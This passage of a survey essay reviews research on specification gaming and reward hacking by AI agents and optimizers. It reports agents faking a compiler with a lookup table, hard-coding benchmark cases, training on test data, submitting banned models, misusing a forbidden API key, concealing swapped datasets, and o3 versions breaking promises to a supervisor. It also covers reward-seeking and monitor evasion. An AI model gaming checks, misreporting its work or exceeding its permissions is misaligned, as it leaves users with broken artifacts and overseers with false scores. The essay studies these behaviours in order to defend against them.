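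The paper counts all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of a network's training time. A kernel that legitimately runs it 1.5 times as fast saves less than 0.7% of the total, and measurement noise can easily hide a gain that small. The 73.8% is therefore better read as how often a better public score did not lead to a useful result. That is still a serious problem for the company installing the winning kernel, though a milder one than cheating.

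The researchers also had the model review its own search history for signs of exploitation. Reviewing after each improvement lowered the exploitation rate on the kernel problems from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the scheduling and packing problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not. These inconsistent results may be mostly due to chance.

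### The compiler that looked up its answers

The same group then studied larger programs in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features and add no requirements beyond the written specification, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets of tests. The researchers measure gaming by the difference between the two pass rates.

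An outer search loop around each agent selected which version of the program to develop further. In one run, the agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. It then produced a fake compiler that looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the outer loop selected it over the real compiler.

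The agent wrote the fake, and the loop selected it. An honest agent would not have written it, but any loop that ranks candidates by visible score alone will favor a fake whenever one turns up. Changing the search strategy changed the size of the gap but did not remove it. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent, all three strategies left gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

Deliberate fakes were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns that came from joining two tables. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was also larger on bigger tasks. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the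 variation.

Adding visible tests helped in some cases and hurt in others. With added tests that combine features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### Wins that failed on new settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) examines why the winners of automated searches fail. Three language models wrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, the model received the current best kernel with detailed measurements and proposed a revision, and the program kept the revision only if it scored higher. The measurements covered a few settings, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a setting that the search had not used.

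Of 53 winners that beat the starting kernel by at least 5% on the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed to do so on the new setting. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. Gallego traced the cause of each failure.

| What went wrong | Winners | Example: speedup on measured settings | Same kernel on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast path for the measured settings, with other settings neglected | 9 | 8.14 times | 0.90 times |
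| Wrong answers from code that never ran during the search | 2 | 36.5 times | Incorrect output |
| A method suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| A real gain, but the new setting already ran at the hardware's limit | 2 | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

In the 8.14 case, a quantity called d equalled 2 in every measured setting. The model added a special branch for that value, with the comment "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The task's rules required code that works for any d and banned fixing its value in advance. The kernel technically complied because it read d while running and then checked whether it was 2. Keeping whatever scored higher was enough to produce this result, even though nobody had asked the models to game the test and they had no data from the held-out runs.

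The 30% partly understates the problem. Three of the task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake, and four winners contained code written specially for it but count as successes because they passed. When Gallego reran those tasks with the disclosure removed, that code disappeared, and one kernel that had run 2.31 times faster on the held-out setting ran at 0.68 times the original speed.

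The study has limits. It used only one type of chip and ran one search per task and model. A language model assigned the causes under Gallego's supervision. A second model that did not see the first's answers agreed with it on whether a case was gamed or benign in 18 of 21 cases.

### Gaming and overfitting

Gallego's table separates two things that many discussions merge. Overfitting means that a search has shaped its winner to accidental features of the test cases. If the bridge in the delivery company's simulator happened to be slow on most of the sampled days, the search may favour a routing program that always avoids it. The program still plans real routes, just somewhat worse ones than its score suggests. Specification gaming means that the winner gets its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. A routing program could recognize the sampled days from their parcel counts,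 for example, and return stored routes. (Pure luck differs from both, since it distorts the score and leaves the program unchanged.)

Overfitting and gaming are hard to separate, because a fast path for one setting is also a fit to the test cases, but the difference matters for risk. Gallego's three overfitted kernels ran at 0.94 to 1.02 times the original speed on the new setting, so their users would lose little beyond the promised gain. The kernels with fast paths or untested code included one that ran at a quarter of the original speed and two that gave wrong answers. Three cases can't establish a rule, but there is reason to expect one, because an overfitted program still does the task on every case, while a gamed program may not do it at all outside the test.

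### Stronger models and longer searches

The 63% calculation assumed a fixed 1% chance of an exploit per candidate, but in practice that chance depends on what writes the candidates. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Specification gaming rose by 32% to 170% after the training in all four pairs. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

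Greater capability can also reduce reward hacking, because a model that can do the real task has less need of a shortcut. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined over successive generations of agents. A search rewrote the agents' supporting software and selected the versions with the best numerical grade, which did not measure hacking. The researchers then measured hacking on 38 kernel cases outside the selection test. The study does not identify which rewrites caused the decline, so nobody knows whether other searches would produce it.

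Selection by score makes an optimizer more prone to gaming in some measurements and less prone in others. The direction probably depends on how hard the honest solution is to find compared with the exploit.

### Retesting a frozen program

Defenders of isolation can reasonably reply that a finished program doesn't change while people examine it. They can test it on new cases for weeks, compare it with the old software and discard it if it performs poorly, all before it affects anyone. Sakana's case supports this. After the company released more than 17,000 kernels, outsiders reran the system's work and found the false speedups within days.

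Held-out tests also catch a great deal, though they can't supply a good candidate if the search hasn't found one. The lookup-table compiler passed none of them. If the outer loop had ranked its versions by hidden score, it would have chosen the real compiler. But that compiler passed only 43% of the hidden tests, so the sensible decision would have been to install neither.

A held-out test helps most when the company uses it only once. If the company runs a new search whenever a program fails, the test becomes part of the search. Suppose the test wrongly passes a bad program 5% of the time. If the company tests up to 20 bad programs, stopping when one passes, the probability that one will pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming independent tries.

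Gallego proves a bound on how quickly this happens, building on earlier work about reusing data. Let $B$ be the range of possible scores, $N$ the number of test cases drawn at random, and $k$ the number of bits of feedback that the search has received. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the winner's score overstates its true average by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

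A search with ten rounds receives at least ten bits, one for each decision to keep or reject a candidate. With three test cases and 95% confidence, $r$ is 1.33 times the range of scores, so the score guarantees nothing. To guarantee accuracy within a tenth of the range, the evaluator needs about 530 cases, or about 67,000 if it returns full measurements each round, as Gallego's did. These are worst-case guarantees, and most searches will do better, but they show how much a designer gains by returning less information to the search and keeping some cases out of it altogether.

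### What held-out tests miss

Testing on held-out cases doesn't fix a faulty scoring program. If the evaluator reads the reference program's leftover answer from memory, it will do so on those cases too, and a kernel that computes nothing will pass them all. The evaluator needs a separate check, preferably with different code on a different machine.

A held-out case must also be hard to guess. Many cryptographic settings come from short public lists, so a model can write a fast path for every entry even if the held-out setting never leaks. Gallego shows that this kind of fast path gains almost nothing when the test draws its setting from a very large range, such as unusual problem sizes. That defence doesn't work against a method suited to the general character of the data, because such a method contains no named settings. The test has to change the data itself to catch it.

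A held-out test can miss the same fault as the original test if both measure the wrong thing. Eight of Gallego's nine neglected-settings kernels gave correct answers on the new setting but ran slower than the original, so they would have passed a held-out test that checked only correctness. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's Claude model wrote under human supervision, passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so even a large held-out sample from it would have missed the fault.

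Inspecting the code covers some of these gaps. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that language model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. In Gallego's study, a simple text search for code that branches on test settings flagged every winner that had gamed the test through an explicit condition. But one kernel with no suspicious-looking code ran at a third of its original speed in the new setting because a shared routine overloaded the chip's fast memory. Another gave wrong answers because a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. Only running such kernels under new conditions would expose them.

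Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a program fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, it passes $n$ random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 300 tests without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with the results at the 95% level. A routing program that runs every morning at 200 depots would then fail about twice a day on average. The calculation also assumes that the test days resemble the days on which the program will run, which becomes less true as the scoring model goes out of date.

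All of these checks assume that the program will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed set of routing rules, but much less reliable when agents use the search to train another model, because that model may be able to distinguish a test from real work.

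## Automated machine learning when the artifact is a model

Suppose the delivery company now wants a model that predicts which parcels will arrive late, so that the depot can load those first. It has 50,000 records of past deliveries but nobody on staff who trains models, so it buys automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which trains the model and makes the design choices a specialist would otherwise make.

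AutoML usually has very little contact with the world, because the software works on stored records and a person decides whether to use the resulting model. If isolation were enough to make an artifact safe, these models would be among the safest.

### From delivery records to a trained model

The company supplies a dataset and a metric, here the share of parcels that the model classifies correctly. The software then works in a cycle:

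1. It sets aside some of the records for comparing candidates and uses the rest for training.
2. It picks a way to prepare the data, such as how to fill in missing parcel weights.
3. It picks a type of model and its settings, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) with 200 trees.
4. It trains that model and scores it on the records it set aside.
5. It uses the scores so far to pick the next combination, and hands over the best model when time runs out.

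The training in step 4 is the inner loop, which fits one model to the data. The outer loop repeats steps 2 to 5 and compares the results. (Some methods, such as population-based training, also change the settings while the models train.) If $\alpha$ stands for the design choices and $\theta$ for the numbers that training adjusts, the whole procedure looks for

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha).$$

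Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, on the validation records (those set aside) or the training records. The formula doesn't measure any other property of the model, such as how easily an attacker can fool it, which columns it relies on or how it handles parcels from a new depot.

Whether the search makes such a property worse depends on how the property relates to the score. Let $S$ be a candidate's score and $R$ its resistance to attack, each in standard deviations from the average candidate. If both follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

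$$E[R \mid S = s] = \rho s.$$

If score and resistance are uncorrelated, the winner is on average as resistant as a candidate picked at random, though its actual resistance is unknown. If their correlation is −0.3, a winner that scores three standard deviations above the mean is on average 0.9 standard deviations below the mean in resistance. A longer search then tends to find a winner with a higher score and lower resistance.

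### Architectures that train quickly and break easily

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, found an apparent negative relation of this kind. They studied neural architecture search, a branch of AutoML that automates the search for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections. They trained architectures from 10 search methods and 7 hand-designed ones on the same three image datasets, then attacked them all.

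A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the searched architectures. On the hardest set of images, the best of them reached 76.8%, against 73.9% for the best hand-designed one. But they were easier to fool with adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice. A standard attack builds such an image in small steps,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_t), y))\big),$$

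where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ the model, $\ell$ the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the step size. Each step nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a set limit. For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, the attack worked against seven searched architectures. Fewer than 10 images were as vulnerable across the hand-designed ones. (This comparison is somewhat lopsided, since seven was all of the hand-designed architectures but only seven in ten of the searched ones.)

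The searched architectures also did worse against other attacks. With 20% of the training labels in one dataset scrambled, the searched models lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy. It was also easier to copy them by sending them queries and to plant a hidden trigger in them.

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to a shortcut in most search methods, which judge candidates early because training each one fully would take too much computation. One popular method takes a single training step before each comparison. This favours architectures that learn fast at the start, and those tend to have a smooth loss, so the gradient points reliably towards lower error. An attacker can follow the same gradient in the opposite direction to increase error. The explanation fits the measurements, but the study did not isolate the shortcut's effect by running the same searches with fully trained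 candidates.

Later researchers made resistance to attack a goal of the search. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) reports that architectures selected for robustness usually outperform both hand-designed ones and those found by ordinary searches. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that reduces error on normal and attacked images together, and concludes that searched architectures need not be worse on harder tasks. Both papers compare models after adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, whereas Pang and colleagues mainly tested models with ordinary training. The later results therefore don't show that ordinary searches have become safer, but they do suggest that the fault lay in what the search measured, and the searches were equally cut off from the world in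 2021 and 2024.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The company's engineer can't read a neural network as if it were a list of routing rules, but can ask for an explanation of its predictions. A common method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the input columns. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the standard calculation gives column $j$ the share

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

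where $\bar{x}_j$ is the column's average. Suppose that two columns, the number of stops on a route and its length, always carry the same value once the software has put them on a common scale. Then only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −1) give identical predictions on every record. According to SHAP, however, the first model relies only on stops and the second only on length, and in the third, longer routes make a late parcel less likely.

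*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how an analyst could exploit this freedom by searching many accurate models for one with a convenient explanation. A lender, for example, might look for a model in which a protected characteristic appears unimportant. The researchers trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets as a baseline. They then ran a standard AutoML program on each dataset for an hour and examined every model that was more accurate than the baseline. On about a third of the datasets, the baseline's most important column stayed in the top three in all of these models, while on a similar share it fell out of the top three in almost all of them.

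In this experiment, the AutoML program optimized only for accuracy, so an honest user of the second group of datasets would have received a different explanation of which features matter without asking for one. On a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

A deliberate search is much faster. When the researchers made the program reduce a chosen column's importance while keeping accuracy high, it found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of those took less than six minutes, including one that took three seconds. In a longer test of 92 columns, the program found no suitable model for 20 of them after 12 hours of searching. A simulation suggests that some columns are harder because importance can shift from one column to another without loss of accuracy only if the two share information.

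The standard for an acceptable model was low: it only had to match a random forest with default settings. A reviewer who insisted on accuracy close to the best available would probably leave the analyst fewer models to choose from. The researchers estimated SHAP values from small samples, so some of the reshuffling may be noise. They report no evidence that anyone has used the trick in practice.

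Still, the result weakens one of the protections isolation is supposed to provide. A person deciding whether to release a model needs some way to judge it, but the pipeline may have selected the explanation they would use along with the model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data run a separate search and check where the reported explanation falls among those of other good models, since one far from the rest is suspect.

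### Research systems that choose by the test score

AI scientist systems automate more of the work than AutoML does. They propose an idea, choose datasets and metrics, run the experiments and write a paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that the underlying language models could not have seen in training. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

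To find out whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Nobody can predict a random flip, so a method that hasn't trained on the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it made itself in five runs, and in three of them it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and did not disclose the change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also failed to disclose it in some of its papers.

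Both systems picked metrics arbitrarily, but neither seemed to pick them to flatter its results. The researchers offered two equally valid metrics and varied which came first in the instructions. Agent Laboratory reported only the first metric in all 20 runs with one order, but reported both in 17 of 20 with the other. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 40% of its runs and substituted measures such as training loss. It also favoured easy datasets when the instructions listed the best previous scores, with 47.1% of its choices coming from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0% without the list.

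Selective reporting was the clearest failure. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use an internal score to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidates, then gave it the same sets with the test results reversed, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

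Validation and test results rarely conflict in ordinary research, so these shares overstate the damage there. But they do show that the test results influence the choice, so the final score no longer comes from a held-out test. Disconnecting the research computer from the internet would not fix this.

Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to spot these failures in finished projects, half of which contained one. They had planted examples of the rarer failures by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. Even with the code and logs, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. A pipeline that releases only its finished output may therefore deprive reviewers of the records they need most.

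### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had far more freedom than AutoML software, including unrestricted internet access. Each agent received a base model, a language model that can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. The agent had 10 hours on one H100 chip to make that model score as high as possible on one benchmark. It had to find or write its own training data and code.

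Each of the 28 tasks paired one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. The leading agents attempted each task three times. The rules banned training on the test data, changing the scoring script and starting from any model other than the assigned one. A separate AI judge read the code from each run. If it flagged a run for using test data or a banned model, that run received the untrained base model's score.

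Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' official assistant versions, trained with far more computing power, averaged 51.1%. The version of *PostTrainBench* published at the ICML 2026 conference reports 27.9% for the best agent.

Much of the improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 raised the function-calling score from 1.5% to 75.9%, which accounts for about a third of its overall gain. About another quarter came from the science questions, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The base models averaged 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

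On narrow targets, though, agents could beat the models' own developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The official models also have to handle conversation, many languages and safety, while each agent trained its model for a single test. The benchmark did not measure what the agents' models lost in other areas, so a buyer of such a model would know only its score on that test, as in Pang and colleagues' study.

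Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the public copy of the function-calling benchmark includes a portion labelled "train" that holds the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it repeatedly, in runs with three of the four base models, possibly just because it misread the label. The 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the judge, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can wrongly pass or fail a run.

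### What the flagged runs contained

In a later audit of newly added agents, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination (using test material in training) across five agents. It flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, or one in seven. Eight of those were on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, where the judge flagged two-thirds of the model's 12 runs.

Some violations were open. An agent using the MiniMax M2.5 model loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code about overfitting. Others were better hidden. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training script, in one case changing only the function names by adding "_custom". It also studied which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. It used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval as well, a milder violation that an agent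 could commit unknowingly.

Two agents broke other rules. After several failed attempts to train its base model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official assistant version of that model, explaining in a comment that everything else had produced garbage. The researchers had given GPT-5.1 Codex Max a key to OpenAI's paid service because some benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, and had forbidden any other use. About two and a half hours into the run, the agent noted the restriction and chose public data instead. At about seven hours, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training examples. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could process.

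Rank and colleagues have thin evidence for the link they see between capability and rule-breaking. The best agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often for breaking rules, but it ran three times as many attempts as Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which inflates its count. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with 21.6% and had no flags. The more worrying finding is that agents could state the rules correctly and still break them.

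### What cutting the connection would have changed

ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* concludes from these results that such agents need robust sandboxing and oversight. A sandbox without internet access would have stopped only some of the violations.

| What an agent did | Did it use the internet? | What would remain possible offline |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded test questions from a public website | Yes | Reading them from the scoring script's files, if the machine stores them |
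| Submitted a ready-made model | Yes | Little, unless the machine already holds such a model |
| Generated data with the grading key | Yes | Nothing |
| Wrote training examples aimed at failed test questions | No | The same |
| Changed the scoring code, in earlier trials | No | The same |
| Relabelled its model so that the script used a different prompt format | No | The same |

Gemini 3 Pro, the agent that relabelled its model, told the user about it in its final message. A person reading that message could have caught the trick without a sandbox.

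The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, say that the most common loophole is finding solutions on the internet. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it found the answer in the project's stored history. Cutting the internet connection would prevent the web lookups, but agents may then turn to the history more often, so whoever runs the benchmark has to delete the history too.

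Disconnection also cuts off resources needed for legitimate work. The PostTrainBench agents mostly obtained their training data legitimately, from public datasets on the web, and two of the seven benchmarks need an outside model to grade the answers. To let the agents do the same work offline, the organizers could stock the machine with approved datasets and keep the test questions and grading key on a second machine that returns only a score. This would block nearly everything in the table, mostly by separating the agent from the test.

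Of these violations, only the misuse of the key directly affected anything outside the experiment, by running up charges on someone else's account. The others would cause harm later, when a company deployed a model that performed worse than its score indicated. The offline arrangement also would not control what a model picks up from permitted training data. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own medical questions and answers to train Gemma-3-4B. A judge can compare such examples with the test questions, but that would not reveal other traits that one model may pass to another through the text it writes.

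## Unintended traits passed on through training

Suppose the delivery company next wants an assistant that answers dispatchers' questions and reassigns parcels when a van breaks down. It trains a language model for the job in a simulator with no connection to any depot. The training procedure doesn't affect real deliveries, but the finished assistant will direct real vans with whatever habits it picked up in the simulator.

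Training adjusts the numbers inside a model in whatever direction raises its score, but it cannot write a goal into the model directly. The trained model may run a search of its own, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. The goal of that search is whatever training produced, which may differ from the score the developers chose.

### Two goals with the same score

Suppose the simulator gives a point for every parcel that reaches its customer, and changes a parcel's record to "delivered" only at the customer's door. An assistant that aims to get parcels to customers would make the same choices there, and earn the same points, as one that aims to make records read "delivered". At a real depot, drivers can mark a parcel as delivered while it is still in the van, so the second assistant could meet its goal by telling drivers to do this.

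If the two goals require different actions in a fraction $d$ of training cases, and each wrong action loses $g$ points, the first assistant's average score is higher by $d\,g$. When $d$ is zero, neither longer training nor a held-out test drawn from the same simulator can distinguish the two assistants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two real cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A model for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

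Nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's training which goal it will pursue in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features are one influence on the agents' later behaviour.

The usual remedy is to vary the training, for example by moving the coin around, so that $d$ is no longer zero. The delivery company could add drivers who mark parcels early, if the simulator's builders anticipate that behavior. But variation can't expose a model that aims at the reward itself, because such a model gets the coin wherever the developers put it.

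### Versions of o3 that sided with the grader

In training, a program called the grader scores a model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

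To tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions, the researchers changed what the models believed:

1. They produced documents in the style of research papers, news articles and textbooks. These described a grader that rewards one thing and an authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
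3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

They trained the beliefs in because a capable model may treat a claim in its prompt as a test. If $r_f$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$, $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the other authority's, then

$$\text{grader gap} = r_f(G_f, D_{\text{not } f}) - r_f(G_{\text{not } f}, D_f).$$

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew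 from 16 percentage points to 78.

The trend also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward during the run. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the models were not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. The method also produced sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The gap was 86 points for a model that others had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

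These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication isn't enough to tell whether Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or whether something particular to the o3 run caused it.

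### How a trait spreads without a reward

A trait can become more common in training even if the grader ignores it, provided that outputs with the trait tend to score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for this. Let $s$ measure how much of the trait an output shows, $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's outputs, and $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. Then

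$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term is positive when the step favours outputs that show the trait. The second term covers traits that researchers measure inside the model, where the same output can get a different value of $s$ after the step. The second term is zero for traits visible in the output. Biologists call this formula the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

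Suppose one in ten of the delivery assistant's answers simply agrees with the dispatcher's guess. The grader rewards only correct answers, but the simulated dispatchers are usually right, so agreeing is usually rewarded. If one training step makes these answers 1.2 times as likely, their share rises from 10% to 12%. After ten steps with the same advantage over other answers, their share is 46%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula in a similar setting. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. They measured how far wrong hints pulled the model's answers towards them, and the formula's estimate closely matched the measured change. In a separate simulation, a trait that accompanied good answers spread,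 one that accompanied bad answers declined, and one that never showed in the outputs could not spread.

The formula requires the output probabilities after the training step, so it can only explain a change that has already happened. To predict a change, developers would have to know in advance which traits will accompany high scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, another framework for measuring these pressures, and reports experiments that support it.

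*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simplified case shows how that could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, it gets 100 attempts to learn the habits that work in each one, but with 500 environments it gets only two. If skill at working out what the grader rewards carries over completely between environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts to practise it either way.

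*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. In each environment, the model reasons about reward with probability $p$ and then earns $u$ on average. Otherwise it relies on local habits and earns $v$:

$$E[R] = p\,u + (1-p)\,v.$$

Training raises $p$ as long as $u$ exceeds $v$. If reward-seeking transfers between environments and local habits don't, adding environments helps $p$ grow before the habits catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, and a commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking, so varied training should strengthen honest general skills too. Still, developers who vary their training to fix the coin problem may be encouraging reward-seeking, the one goal that variation can't expose.

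### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole in a coding test, may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study from Anthropic as evidence that reward hacking can generalize to sabotage of research. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task.

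One response is to have a monitor penalize every hack it detects during training, but monitors miss some hacks. If a monitor detects nine kinds of hack out of ten, training makes those nine less likely, while the tenth still receives full reward and becomes more common. Hu and colleagues point out that a monitor that was useful early in training may fail to detect hacking later on.

Their alternative, called GRAFT, gives the model extra parameters that the developers remove after training. When the monitor detects a hack, the resulting update changes only those parameters. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, GRAFT prevented hacks, including some the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. Nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

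Another method, inoculation prompting, gives the model an acceptable explanation for the bad behaviour during training, for example by telling it that the exercise permits cheating. A model that cheats with permission is less likely to become dishonest in general. Højmark and colleagues describe the benefit as partial. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that after fixes of this kind, models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it.

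One of Evans's examples is a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. It usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to food. If the delivery company tested such a model with questions from its inland depots, it would find nothing wrong until it opened a depot at a harbour and prompts began to mention the sea.

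### Number lists that carry a preference

Traits can also spread through training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experiment works:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. They have the teacher write something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers like 845, 778, 982.
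3. They make sure that the resulting data contains no explicit mention of the trait.
4. They train another model, the student, on this data alone.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes answers that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

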